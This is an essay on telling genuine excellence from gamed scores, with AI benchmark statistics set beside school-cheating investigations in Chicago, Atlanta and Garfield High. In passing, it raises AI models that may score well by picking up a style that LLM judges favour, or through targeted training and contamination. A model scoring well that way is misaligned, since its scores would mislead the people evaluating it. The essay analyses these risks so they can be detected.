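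In a further analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues used both the group and the scoring format to predict how strongly two benchmarks would correlate. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a group. The sharpest divide was between benchmarks that use another language model to judge the answers and those that don't. If a model's outstanding score is the only one in the table that came from such a judge, the format is an obvious suspect. (That doesn't settle whether the model gives better answers or has merely picked up a style that judges like.)

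Sometimes a benchmark may not measure what its label suggests. BBQ tests social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. In one, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

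Companies that report a bias benchmark with a new model often report only BBQ. Suppose a new model has an excellent BBQ accuracy score and ordinary scores on other bias benchmarks. An analyst who trusts the benchmarks' labels will see an outlier on one metric, but the score may not look unusual when compared with the model's reasoning results.

### Allowing for model size

The strong correlations between capability benchmarks may arise mainly because the benchmarks separate large models from small ones. The open models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not controlled for general ability.

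*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) is a master's thesis centred on this problem. Psychologists often explain correlations between test scores with a *latent factor model*, which assumes that a few unobserved abilities underlie many scores. This method ignores model size when applied to language models, and Kearns argued that the main "ability" it finds is often little more than a stand-in for size. He made the same criticism of Ruan and colleagues' principal components.

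In Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, a model's size helps predict its capabilities, which then predict its benchmark scores with some measurement error. When he fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, it described the scores better than a latent factor model, after allowing for the complexity of each, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the method based on principal components. These findings come from one thesis and one leaderboard, so the particular capabilities it identified may not hold up elsewhere. The case for taking size into account is much stronger, and simple arithmetic shows how much size can matter.

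Imagine that a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark each correlate at 0.9 with the logarithm of model size, and at 0.85 with each other. Among models of equal size, the correlation between the benchmarks is

(0.85 − 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04 / 0.19 = 0.21

Suppose a model of average size scores +1.3 in mathematics, about three standard deviations above other models of its size, and 0.2 in science. An analyst who ignores size would predict a science score of 0.85 × 1.3 = 1.1, so the actual score looks unusually low, at 1.7 standard deviations below the prediction. It is unremarkable once the analyst allows for size, because the predicted score drops to about 0.3.

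Comparing VibeThinker-3B, the small model from the opening, with models of similar size could remove the suspicion attached to its weaker science score. It would not explain the model's superb mathematics score, which would look even more remarkable beside theirs.

### When "they measure different things" is a good defence

Teacher D was 2.1 standard deviations above average in mathematics. Suppose the district gives D's pupils a second mathematics test, and D scores less than 1 standard deviation above average. If the two tests correlate at 0.59 across teachers, as in Houston, about 38% of teachers with D's first score would score that low on the second, and D can reasonably say that the tests often disagree. If the tests correlate at 0.9, only about 2% would, and D needs a better explanation.

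The correlation between the tests has to come from teachers or models other than D. D's own results cannot be used to show that the tests measure different things, because those results are what is in dispute. Describing how the tests differ is not enough either. Teachers' results on Procedures and Problem Solving barely agreed, though the two sound like much the same subject, while models' rankings agreed closely on reasoning and knowledge, which sound like different abilities.

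The other units should also be comparable with the one under suspicion. A teacher's comparison group should be other teachers with value-added estimates over a similar number of years, and a small model's should be other small models. Defenders and accusers can both usually find a correlation that helps their case by picking an unusually varied group, so both should explain their choice.

Even a low correlation shows only that a profile is common. If a third of a district's teachers coached their pupils for the state test and the rest did not, the coaching would weaken the correlation between the state test and any other test. Each coached teacher could cite that weak correlation as a defence. AI developers can create the same problem by preparing their models for some benchmarks and not others. Rankings on different benchmarks agree more closely once every model has had the same preparation.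 A better estimate of the correlation would come from schools or models that had no reason to aim at either metric, such as schools that took both tests before any money depended on them.

A developer who defends an outstanding score on one reasoning benchmark by saying that the benchmark measures something the others miss can no longer advertise that score as evidence that the model is good at reasoning in general.

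## Can a ceiling make an all-round performer look like an outlier?

A teacher or developer can also answer the suspicion without claiming a speciality, by arguing that the unit may be excellent at everything and that the other tests were too easy to show it. A *ceiling effect* is the loss of information when many units score at or near a metric's maximum. If an able class and a brilliant class both get full marks in reading, their reading scores cannot distinguish the two teachers. A harder mathematics test can, and the better teacher then seems outstanding only at mathematics.

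Suppose a unit is three standard deviations above average in two abilities, and that tests of these abilities correlate at 0.7. The examiners then replace the second test with an easier version, on which the top fifth of units (those above +0.84) get full marks. An analyst still predicts the first score by multiplying the second by 0.7, and divides the residual by its standard deviation of 0.71.

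| | Second test without a cap | Second test capped at +0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the first test | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Score on the second test | 3.00 | 0.84 |
| First score predicted from the second | 2.10 | 0.59 |
| Residual | 0.90 | 2.41 |
| Residual in standard deviations | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Flag at two standard deviations | no | **yes** |

Both columns show the same unit, which has no narrow skill and has not gamed anything. The cap turns its ordinary residual into a very large one.

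The earlier calculations about chance do not prevent this mistake. At a correlation of 0.7, only 6% of units at +3 on one test should fall below +1 on the other. With this cap, all of them do, because no unit can score higher than +0.84.

### What a cap does to the flag

The analyst in the table knew the correlation between the uncapped tests. Someone with only the capped scores will find a correlation of 0.67, too close to 0.7 to reveal a ceiling. The unit's residual is still 3.0 standard deviations.

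The two-standard-deviation rule would flag about 24 of 1,000 honest units, roughly as many as it should. But 11 of those flags would fall on the 200 units at the cap and 13 on the other 800, so a unit at the cap would be more than three times as likely to be flagged. The rule also becomes slightly too lenient below the cap. A unit with an average second score would have been flagged for a first score above 1.43 without the cap, but now needs one above 1.57. The cap therefore makes strong honest units more likely to be flagged and a mediocre unit that games the first test slightly less likely to be.

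Easier tests lower the correlation further. It drops to 0.60 if half of all units reach the maximum and to 0.46 if four in five do. An analyst who sees 0.46 may conclude that the tests measure different things when one of them is merely too easy.

### How severe a ceiling has to be for teachers

Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, studied how ceilings in pupils' tests affect teachers' value-added estimates. Such ceilings had become more common in the United States as education policy focused on getting pupils to proficiency. Ceilings over a wide range of severity made a negligible difference to the estimates. The estimates changed significantly only when ceilings were nearly as severe as those in minimum-competency tests, which check whether pupils have reached a basic standard and are easy for most of them.

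A mild ceiling has little effect, probably because few pupils hit it. In a class of 25 where each pupil who hits the maximum loses three points of visible progress, the class average falls by 0.6 points if five pupils hit it and by 2.4 if 20 do. Teachers' true effects in the earlier invented example had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the smaller loss hardly matters, but the larger one could make an excellent teacher look ordinary.

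This limits how often a teacher can use a ceiling to explain an outlying score. A few pupils with full marks in reading will not account for the gap between Teacher D's results in mathematics and reading.

### Floors on very hard tests

A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores shows both. With its slope set to 1, a model's expected score depends only on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

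| Capability minus difficulty | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

A typical model and a much better one, two units apart in capability, might score 50% and 88% on a benchmark of medium difficulty. On a very hard one, they might score 0.2% and 1.8%, a difference few people would notice. The better model then looks like a specialist in whatever the medium benchmark covers, although its lead in capability is the same on both.

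GDPx, a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, finance and law, is so hard that the best model scored just 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), so no model could lead another by more than 12 points. If people compare raw percentages, a model that is well ahead on other benchmarks will seem less impressive on GDPx.

The floor isn't always zero, nor the ceiling 100%. As Ho and colleagues noted, random guessing gets about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and errors in a benchmark can hold even a perfect model below full marks. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score 96%. (A model that scores 99% on such a benchmark deserves a closer look, since it must have agreed with some of the errors.)

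### Old and new AI benchmarks in 2026

AI models improve so quickly that they reach the ceiling of many benchmarks within a few years. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models have scored above 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and that MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, shows a similar pattern. Developers of newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report scores on either test. They may have other reasons, such as cost or marketing, so a missing score does not prove that a model had reached the ceiling.

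Newer tests leave more room. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. The new version replaced some tests with harder ones and removed saturated questions from another. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, among its "legacy" evaluations.

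Leading models are well spread out on the new index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported scores of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 57 for GPT-6 Astra, 50 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 49 for Claude Fable 5.1. Later in November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65. The two Fable models are 16 points apart on the index, but two models that both score above 90 on MMLU must be less than ten points apart on it. Someone comparing a new model's scores on MMLU and a recent benchmark could easily mistake a broad improvement for a narrow talent.

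The change of tests also widened the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weights, though its developer had promised the weights but not yet released them. A ceiling on the old tests could have hidden part of that gap. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, offered another explanation, that private questions had removed the gains developers made by optimizing for public ones. Version 5 made the tests both harder and more private, and gave more weight to agentic tasks, so the wider gap is not good evidence for either explanation over the other.

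Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common the problem is across 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark *saturated* when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are merely indistinguishable, the benchmark is *stagnated*. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected in that gap:

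saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on one assumption. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 94% on 10,000 questions. The index is 0.91, or very high saturation, if the benchmark is treated as having 100 questions, but practically zero if all 10,000 are counted. When the researchers used the full counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

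The index also cannot identify a ceiling by itself, because it is high whenever the top scores are close together. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 post in the thezvi newsletter, noted that the leading models tied at 62 on the Intelligence Index once Claude Fable 5.2 ran at a more reasonable setting than its maximum. That tie is not evidence of a ceiling, because a better model could score much higher.

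### Recovering what the cap hid

Publishing the distribution of scores takes almost no effort. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of how AI agents plan around a user's preferences, compared several ways of describing the user to the agent. Its benchmark distinguished all five pairs of methods it compared when the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, but only three with GPT-4o and two with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude, four of the six methods had perfect scores on most tasks. *SimGuide* recommends reporting the share of perfect scores beside the average, which would let readers see that scores had reached the benchmark's ceiling, though not how large the real differences between methods were.

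To find that out, examiners need harder questions. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend updating tests regularly and making them larger, since larger tests were less saturated. Keeping questions private did not seem to help, although only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. However, harder questions may measure a different ability. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks as tests of passive reasoning and the third as a test of adapting to interactive environments, so a model could do well on one kind and badly on the other for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A harder test can also become too easy. GPT-6 Astra already scores 99.9% on the third ARC-AGI benchmark with OpenAI's harness.

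Another option is to stretch the ends of the scale by converting a score p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On a log-odds scale, moving from 98% to 99% counts for 0.70 and moving from 50% to 51% for only 0.04, which makes sense because the first change halves the errors. But on a test of 100 questions, each change is a single question, so near the ceiling the conversion magnifies differences due to luck as well as ability. It also gives a perfect score an infinite value.

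*Censored regression* treats each perfect score as "at least this high". The analyst fits a line by maximum likelihood, where an ordinary score contributes the probability density at that score and a score at the cap contributes the probability of reaching or exceeding the cap. In the worked example, the best estimate of the unit's hidden second score would be about 2.2.

This estimate is much closer to the truth than 0.84, but it can't help clear the unit. It is high mainly because of the first score, which is the one under suspicion. A unit that cheated to get +3 on the first test and just reached the maximum on the second would get the same estimate. The method also assumes that scores above the cap would have followed the normal curve, which nobody can check from the capped test.

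Researchers can also link benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, as Ho and colleagues did. Suppose a model scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Those scores have log-odds of 2.9 and −1.0, so with the slope set to 1, the benchmarks are 3.9 units apart in difficulty. If another model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, its log-odds are 1.0, and the curve predicts log-odds of 4.9 on the easy one, or 99%. If the model does score 99%, its two scores fit an all-round performer, and neither leaves a residual worth investigating.

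With version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a similar scale called the Progress Index, which IT之家 says draws on the method behind Epoch AI's index. Linked scales are probably the best way to compare models across several years, but they are least reliable at the top. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The method also describes a model's capability with a single number, so a real specialist can look like a slightly better all-rounder.

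### Checking for a ceiling

A ceiling can explain the profile only if the unit's other scores are near the maximum, not just near the average. In the worked example, the unit had full marks on its "ordinary" test. A unit with half marks on that test would have had room to score higher, so its profile would need a different explanation.

For Teacher D, the analyst has to look at pupils' actual marks in reading and science, because value-added scores don't show whether pupils reached the maximum. A class that gets full marks two years running shows no progress, however much it has learned. A ceiling is a serious possibility if 20 of D's 25 pupils scored 48 or more out of 50 in both subjects, but not if the class averaged 31.

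A ceiling can't explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's uneven scores. When version 5 of the index came out, Kimi had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. According to IT之家, it scored 67% there, but only 37% on HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The best models scored 68% and 63% on those two, about 30 points higher than Kimi on each. The cause could instead be a real strength, targeted training, contamination or some luck on a benchmark of only 66 tasks.

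VibeThinker-3B, the small model from the opening, fails it too. The leading large models scored far higher in graduate-level science, so its score there was not close to the ceiling. A ceiling may still have affected the mathematics comparison that made the model famous. It scored 94.3 out of 100, so even a far larger model could not have beaten it by more than 5.7 points.

Passing the check makes a ceiling plausible but doesn't rule out gaming, since a unit with full marks on the easy tests could still have cheated on the hard one. The next step is a harder test of the abilities the easy tests measured, because those tests could not separate the top performers. An all-round performer should do very well on it, though probably less well than on the test where it first stood out.

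## What separates outstanding teaching from manipulated scores?

A harder test would show how much Teacher D's pupils know, but not whether somebody changed their answers on the first one. To find that out, the district needs *process evidence*, or traces of how a score came about. Jacob and Levitt worked out how to find such traces in the records of Chicago's public schools. They had the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave to every question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000, a multiple-choice test with one section on reading and three on mathematics.

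Cheating would not have been difficult, because schools received the test papers a week or two early and staff "cleaned" the answer sheets afterward by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. To detect cheating, Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms with both a jump in scores that vanished the next year and answers that the pupils were unlikely to have given by themselves.

### The two warning signs

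For the first sign, they ranked each class by its average gain, compared with other classes in the same subject, grade and year. They then ranked the gains that the same pupils made in the following year. With ranks running from 0 to 1, the measure is

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.97 one year and 0.05 the next has a fluctuation of 0.94 + 0.90 = 1.84, close to the maximum of 2. If the second rank is 0.40, the fluctuation is 1.30. Pupils of a good teacher should keep much of what they learned, so their next gain should be fairly normal, whereas scores that a teacher raised by altering answers should fall the next year because the pupils learned nothing from the changes.

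The second sign takes more work. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and scores from other years to predict how likely the pupil was to choose each answer to each question. They then calculated four measures for every class:

1. The improbability of the most surprising block of identical answers to consecutive questions.
2. The overall similarity of the pupils' answers, after allowing for the predictions.
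3. The variation in that similarity from question to question, which rises if someone changes only a few questions for many pupils.
4. The extent to which pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with other pupils who had the same total.

If ten pupils each have a 95% chance of getting each of five consecutive questions right, the probability that all ten answer all five correctly is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If each chance is 40%, the probability is about one in 10²⁰. This calculation treats classmates as independent, which they aren't, so Jacob and Levitt used it only to rank classes against one another. They squared each class's ranks on the four measures and added the squares, as they had for the first sign.

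Honest teaching can produce some of these patterns. If a class spends a term on the Underground Railroad and the reading test includes a passage about it, most pupils will get those questions right. Jacob and Levitt admitted they could not easily tell this apart from cheating on one passage. But such a class has no particular reason to make a huge overall gain and then lose it, so it should seldom show both signs.

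### How many classrooms cheated?

Some honest classes will show both signs by chance. To estimate how many, Jacob and Levitt looked at classes that were only slightly above average on one sign, where they expected little cheating, and counted how often those classes were extreme on the other. Among classes with mildly unusual answers, 3.8% were in the top twentieth for fluctuation. Among classes with mildly unusual fluctuation, 2.6% were in the top twentieth for odd answers. If the two signs are unrelated in honest classes, the share that shows both should be

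0.038 × 0.026 = 0.001

That is one classroom in a thousand. On a typical section of the test, about 12 in a thousand showed both signs, 11 more than that. By these figures, about 11 of every 12 flagged classrooms had cheated, but nobody could tell from the figures which ones had not.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on at least one of the four test sections in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, or about 200 classrooms. The estimate ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% depending on the cutoffs, and their later work put it at 3 to 5%. With the strictest cutoffs, they detected cheating in an average of 1.1% of classrooms per section and in 3.4% of classrooms on any section, so a class caught cheating was caught on an average of about 1.3 sections. Most of the cheating they detected was therefore confined to one section, which gives some support to the common suspicion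 of results that stand out on only one metric.

They called the estimate a minimum because their method misses a lot. To find out how much, they altered real answer sheets and checked how many classes the method flagged. They also simulated good teachers, whose pupils improved on the easiest questions they had been getting wrong and kept 80% of the gain.

| Answers improved | Flagged: crude cheat | Flagged: careful cheat | Flagged: good teacher |
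|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per pupil, a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 6 per pupil, half the class | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| 9 per pupil, the whole class | 89% | 91% | 37% |

The last row shows that a teacher who honestly raised every pupil's score by nine questions would have more than a one-in-three chance of looking like a cheat. Such teachers are rare, since only about one class in a thousand gained that much, but they are the ones a district would most like to reward. Jacob and Levitt suggested that a district planning to discipline anyone should use a stricter rule, such as requiring most of the gain to disappear.

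There is other evidence that the method detects cheating. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, they found no sign of cheating. In the real classes, it was about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Coincidence would not explain why it also rose in low-scoring classes after 1996, when Chicago began to hold back pupils with low scores and put weak schools on probation.

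### The retest of 117 classrooms

In 2002 Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's public schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for the district's yearly retests. The next year's scores did not exist yet, so they had to choose using only the gains so far and the patterns in that year's answers. Three to four weeks after the main test, specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version and guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results.

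The researchers chose 76 suspected classrooms. Of these, 51 had both large gains and suspicious answers. Another 21 had suspicious answers without large gains, perhaps because a weak teacher had cheated to hide how little the pupils had learned. Anonymous callers had accused the other four. For comparison, the researchers included 17 classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers, and 24 chosen at random.

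The results are in the test's own points, of which a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

| Classrooms | Reading gain, 2001 to 2002 | Reading change on retest | Mathematics gain, 2001 to 2002 | Mathematics change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
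| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The 17 classes with large gains and ordinary answers provide a direct test of whether outstanding teaching can be told apart from manipulated scores. Their mathematics gains were almost as large as those of the prime suspects, so an analyst who saw only totals would have suspected them too. Jacob and Levitt had predicted that these classes would keep their gains. The classes kept all of their gain in reading and 89% of it in mathematics, while the prime suspects kept 44% in reading and 64% in mathematics.

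The honest high scorers' results are evidence against two other explanations for the suspects' losses: regression to the mean, and a lack of effort because staff told pupils that the retest did not count. Both should also have lowered scores in the honest high-scoring classes, which barely fell. The small drop in the random classes is further evidence that effort was not the main problem.

The two groups overlap somewhat, which is not visible in the averages. No class in the honest group lost more than 7 points in reading, while more than 80% of the prime suspects did. The rest of the suspects had reading results that an honest class could have had. In mathematics, the suspects' gain after the retest was still 19.3 points, above the district average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt thought this was because they had selected classes partly for large gains, which would have brought in some honest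 teachers with unusually successful classes.

A retest also cannot prove that the 17 classes they labeled "good teachers" had good teachers. If the pupils had a bad teacher or a bad test day the year before, an average teacher could have produced a large gain. Somebody may have cheated in a way the method did not detect. Because the retest was another version of the same test, pupils who had been coached in its format could have kept their advantage.

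Jacob and Levitt also used the retest to check which kinds of odd answers best predicted a fall in scores. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than others, roughly the combined effect of the other three measures. This would make sense if students usually learn to answer the easier questions first, while someone changing answers in a hurry pays little attention to difficulty. Blocks of identical answers look suspicious, but they were a poor predictor.

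In 29 of the classrooms, scores fell on average by more than a school year's progress, and the district opened investigations. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade of Chicago disciplining anyone for cheating on this test.

### Garfield High School, 1982

Poor retest results helped expose cheating in Chicago. The retest of Jaime Escalante's calculus class at Garfield, the case from the opening, had the opposite result, and people often misread it. Eighteen of the pupils had passed the Advanced Placement exam, which can earn high-school pupils college credit. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which marked the exam, asked 14 of them to retake it. According to *Stand and Deliver Revisited*, 12 agreed, and all 12 passed with only a weekend to prepare.

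The reporter Jay Mathews spent years investigating the story, which the film *Stand and Deliver* made famous. His account appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *The Escalante Equation* (1988). An examiner reading answers to question six noticed the same errors in two booklets. Other examiners found two more matching pairs, and all six pupils had sat the exam in the same room at Garfield. ETS then checked all 18 exams and concluded that 12 had answers to question six that suggested copying. Those 12 and two others also had multiple-choice answers that matched another pupil's to a degree expected in only one case in 100,000.

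One of Escalante's pupils wrote that their steps were bound to look alike because their teacher accepted only his own way of solving problems. That could explain the similar methods, and perhaps some of the agreement on the multiple-choice questions, since pupils with the same teacher tend to know the same things. It is much less convincing for question six. Mathews obtained ten of the exams with the pupils' permission, and in nine of them the pupil started with the wrong formula, made various errors and then made the same mistake in a substitution. ETS's reviewers had noted that this mistake did not follow from the lines before it, so learning the same method would not normally lead nine pupils to make it.

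Two pupils told Mathews, on condition of anonymity, that near the end of the exam a classmate had passed round a piece of paper with a solution to question six. They said nobody had copied anything else. Four others denied any copying, and Escalante stood by his class. Nearly all of the former pupils then signed a letter of denial, including one of the two who had admitted the copying. He said his story had been a joke to test whether Mathews was working for ETS.

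Mathews eventually decided that pupils had copied. In *Sad tales of AP tests gone wrong*, a 2013 Washington Post column, he wrote that at least nine had cheated on the first exam and that ETS had been right to order the retest, but also that their success on the retest proved they knew the material. They could have both cheated and known the material, because pupils who knew enough calculus to pass might still have copied one difficult answer. They were therefore almost equally likely to pass the retest whether or not they had copied.

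The retest therefore showed whether these pupils could do calculus, which was what mattered most to a college. It provided very little evidence about question six. Finding out how the pupils produced their first answers requires looking at the booklets and talking to the people who were in the room.

Escalante's other results are further evidence of good teaching, because a slip of paper in one exam room cannot explain a record that began three years earlier and continued for years under closer scrutiny. Two of his five candidates passed in 1979, and six of eight in 1980. By 1987, 73% of Garfield's candidates were passing, the fifth-highest rate in the country, according to school officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times.

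A poor retest would not have been conclusive either. Mathews's column describes a pupil in Virginia who had to repeat a government exam because a supervisor had allowed too much time. The retest came five months after the course ended, when he was less well prepared. Chicago retested after only three to four weeks and used comparison classes, which helped to avoid mistaking this kind of decline for evidence of manipulation.

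### Erasures in Atlanta

When someone erases an answer on a paper test, a scanner can detect the faint mark left behind. Investigators have counted *wrong-to-right erasures*, where the pupil or someone else replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, since well before the Chicago study. At Stratfield, an award-winning primary school in Connecticut, the rate of erasures in 1996 was up to five times that of other schools in the district, and 89% of the changes were wrong-to-right. Scores fell significantly when the pupils retook the test.

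The largest case was in Atlanta, Georgia. Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*, describe how the state identified suspicious classrooms on its 2009 test. It flagged a class if the average number of wrong-to-right erasures was above

state average + 3 × (standard deviation among pupils / √class size)

Suppose the state average is 2 per pupil, with a standard deviation of 2.5. For a class of 25, the threshold is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. If a teacher corrects six answers for each of eight pupils, the class average rises by 48/25, or about 1.9, which takes a typical class over the threshold. The same amount of cheating spread over three classes would probably go unnoticed.

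The formula treats pupils as independent. If a teacher tells everyone to check their work, the whole class may correct more errors, so an honest class can land above the line for reasons other than chance. A pupil who notices that their answers are one column out will also produce a long run of corrections. Erasure counts have one advantage over score jumps, because illness or a disrupted test day will not produce many corrections.

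Georgia used the counts to decide where to look further. Investigators examined just over 60% of Atlanta's primary and middle schools in detail and interviewed staff. They found systemic misconduct in more than three-quarters of these schools, and educators confessed in more than half, which confirmed the statistical evidence. Dozens of teachers and administrators later accepted sanctions, pleaded guilty or were convicted.

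Even in a flagged classroom, many scores were probably sound. Sass and his co-authors estimated that somebody had altered the answers of 7,064 of the 11,553 pupils in such classrooms, or 61%. They based their estimate of normal erasures on 2013, after the cheating had ended. Teachers had tended to help the pupils who seemed weakest.

Erasures cannot reveal a teacher who leaked the questions in advance or hinted at answers during the test. Those methods reduce the number of erasures, because pupils write the correct answer the first time. Apperson, Bueno and Sass (2016), in *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, looked for this kind of cheating in an unnamed large urban district. They subtracted each pupil's wrong-to-right erasures from the pupil's correct answers to estimate how many were right at first. When state monitors arrived in 2010, that number fell sharply in grades 1 and 2 but hardly changed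 in grades 3 to 5. Teachers in grades 1 and 2 read the questions aloud, which would have made it easy to stress the right answer.

### Questions that nobody has practised

Coaching may not leave odd answer patterns or erasures, so researchers detect it with an *audit test*, which covers the same skills as the official test but has less predictable questions and no rewards attached. In an invented example, two classes each score 80% on an official test whose questions closely resemble those of past years.

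| | Official test | Audit test |
|---|---|---|
| Typical class | 60% | 60% |
| Class with excellent teaching | 80% | 76% |
| Class coached for the official test | 80% | 62% |

The first class keeps 16 of its 20 extra points on the audit test, and the second keeps only 2. Both might have passed Chicago's retest, which used another version of the familiar test.

In a 1991 study, Koretz and three colleagues gave pupils in one district a test that the district had stopped using four years earlier. The pupils scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when the test was official.

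Jennings and Bearak looked for the same problem within individual official tests, using questions from three states. Pupils did better on the standards that had taken up more of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers concentrated on what was likely to come up. This is weaker evidence than an audit test provides, though, because examiners may ask most often about the skills that any good teacher would emphasize.

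A gain confined to predictable questions is good evidence of score inflation, but it doesn't show who caused it or how. Drilling, dropping untested topics and leaking the questions could all produce the coached class's results, and only leaking is clearly cheating. A district would need evidence of how the class was prepared to tell them apart.

### What pupils keep a year later

If a gain represents real learning, some of it should last. Jacob and Levitt checked this for the tenth of classes with the largest gains and sorted them by how suspicious their answers were. Classes with ordinary answers kept 81% of their excess gain a year later, while the most suspicious 1% kept only 13%. Classes with ordinary answers kept a similar share even when their gains were in the top 1%, so the size of the gains doesn't fully explain the difference.

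Part of the pattern may come from the method. Jacob and Levitt used pupils' later scores to predict their earlier answers, so a class's correct answers would look more surprising if its scores fell the next year. The 2002 retest does not have this problem because its researchers had no later scores to use.

A rule that treated every gain that later disappears as cheating would also flag honest teachers. *Cramming* (Gilraine and Penney, 2021) studies a North Carolina policy that started in the 2008–09 school year. Pupils who narrowly failed the state test in mathematics or English had to retake it within one to three weeks, and their schools were under strong pressure to get them to pass. Teachers used that time to prepare them intensively, often focusing on two or three skills from the test. Pupils who had passed did enrichment activities, which in some schools meant watching films.

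The pupils had failed the first test partly through bad luck, so their scores would have risen on the second even without cramming. Gilraine and Penney therefore modelled each score as ability plus error, used published estimates of the test's reliability to work out how much of the rise was luck, and attributed the rest to cramming. They estimated that cramming raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.083 in English.

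To measure how much of the gain from cramming lasted, researchers compared pupils who had narrowly failed the first test with pupils who had narrowly passed it. The groups were nearly identical except that the pupils who failed had then crammed. A year later, the crammers were ahead by 0.041 standard deviations in mathematics, about 30% of the original gain, and by 0.032 in English. After three years the advantage was about 0.014 in both subjects, and the cramming had no detectable effect on high-school graduation or college entrance scores.

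The surviving shares look uncomfortably like those from Chicago.

| Source of the gain | Share left after a year |
|---|---|
| Chicago, less suspicious half of classes | 81% |
| Chicago, 80th to 95th percentile for suspicious answers | 49% |
| Chicago, 95th to 99th percentile | 32% |
| Chicago, most suspicious 1% | 13% |
| North Carolina, cramming in English | 39% |
| North Carolina, cramming in mathematics | 29% |
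| Smaller classes in the Project STAR experiment | about 25% |

(The Chicago figures are for the classes with the largest tenth of gains. The original paper labels them as the share lost, but its own arithmetic shows that they are the share kept.)

The studies measured different gains in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. An analyst who saw only that two-thirds of a gain had disappeared could not tell whether a class had crammed for the test or had given highly suspicious answers. Fading also does not show that a gain was worthless. Most of the test-score benefit of Project STAR, an experiment with smaller classes, disappeared within a year, yet researchers later found large improvements in the pupils' earnings.

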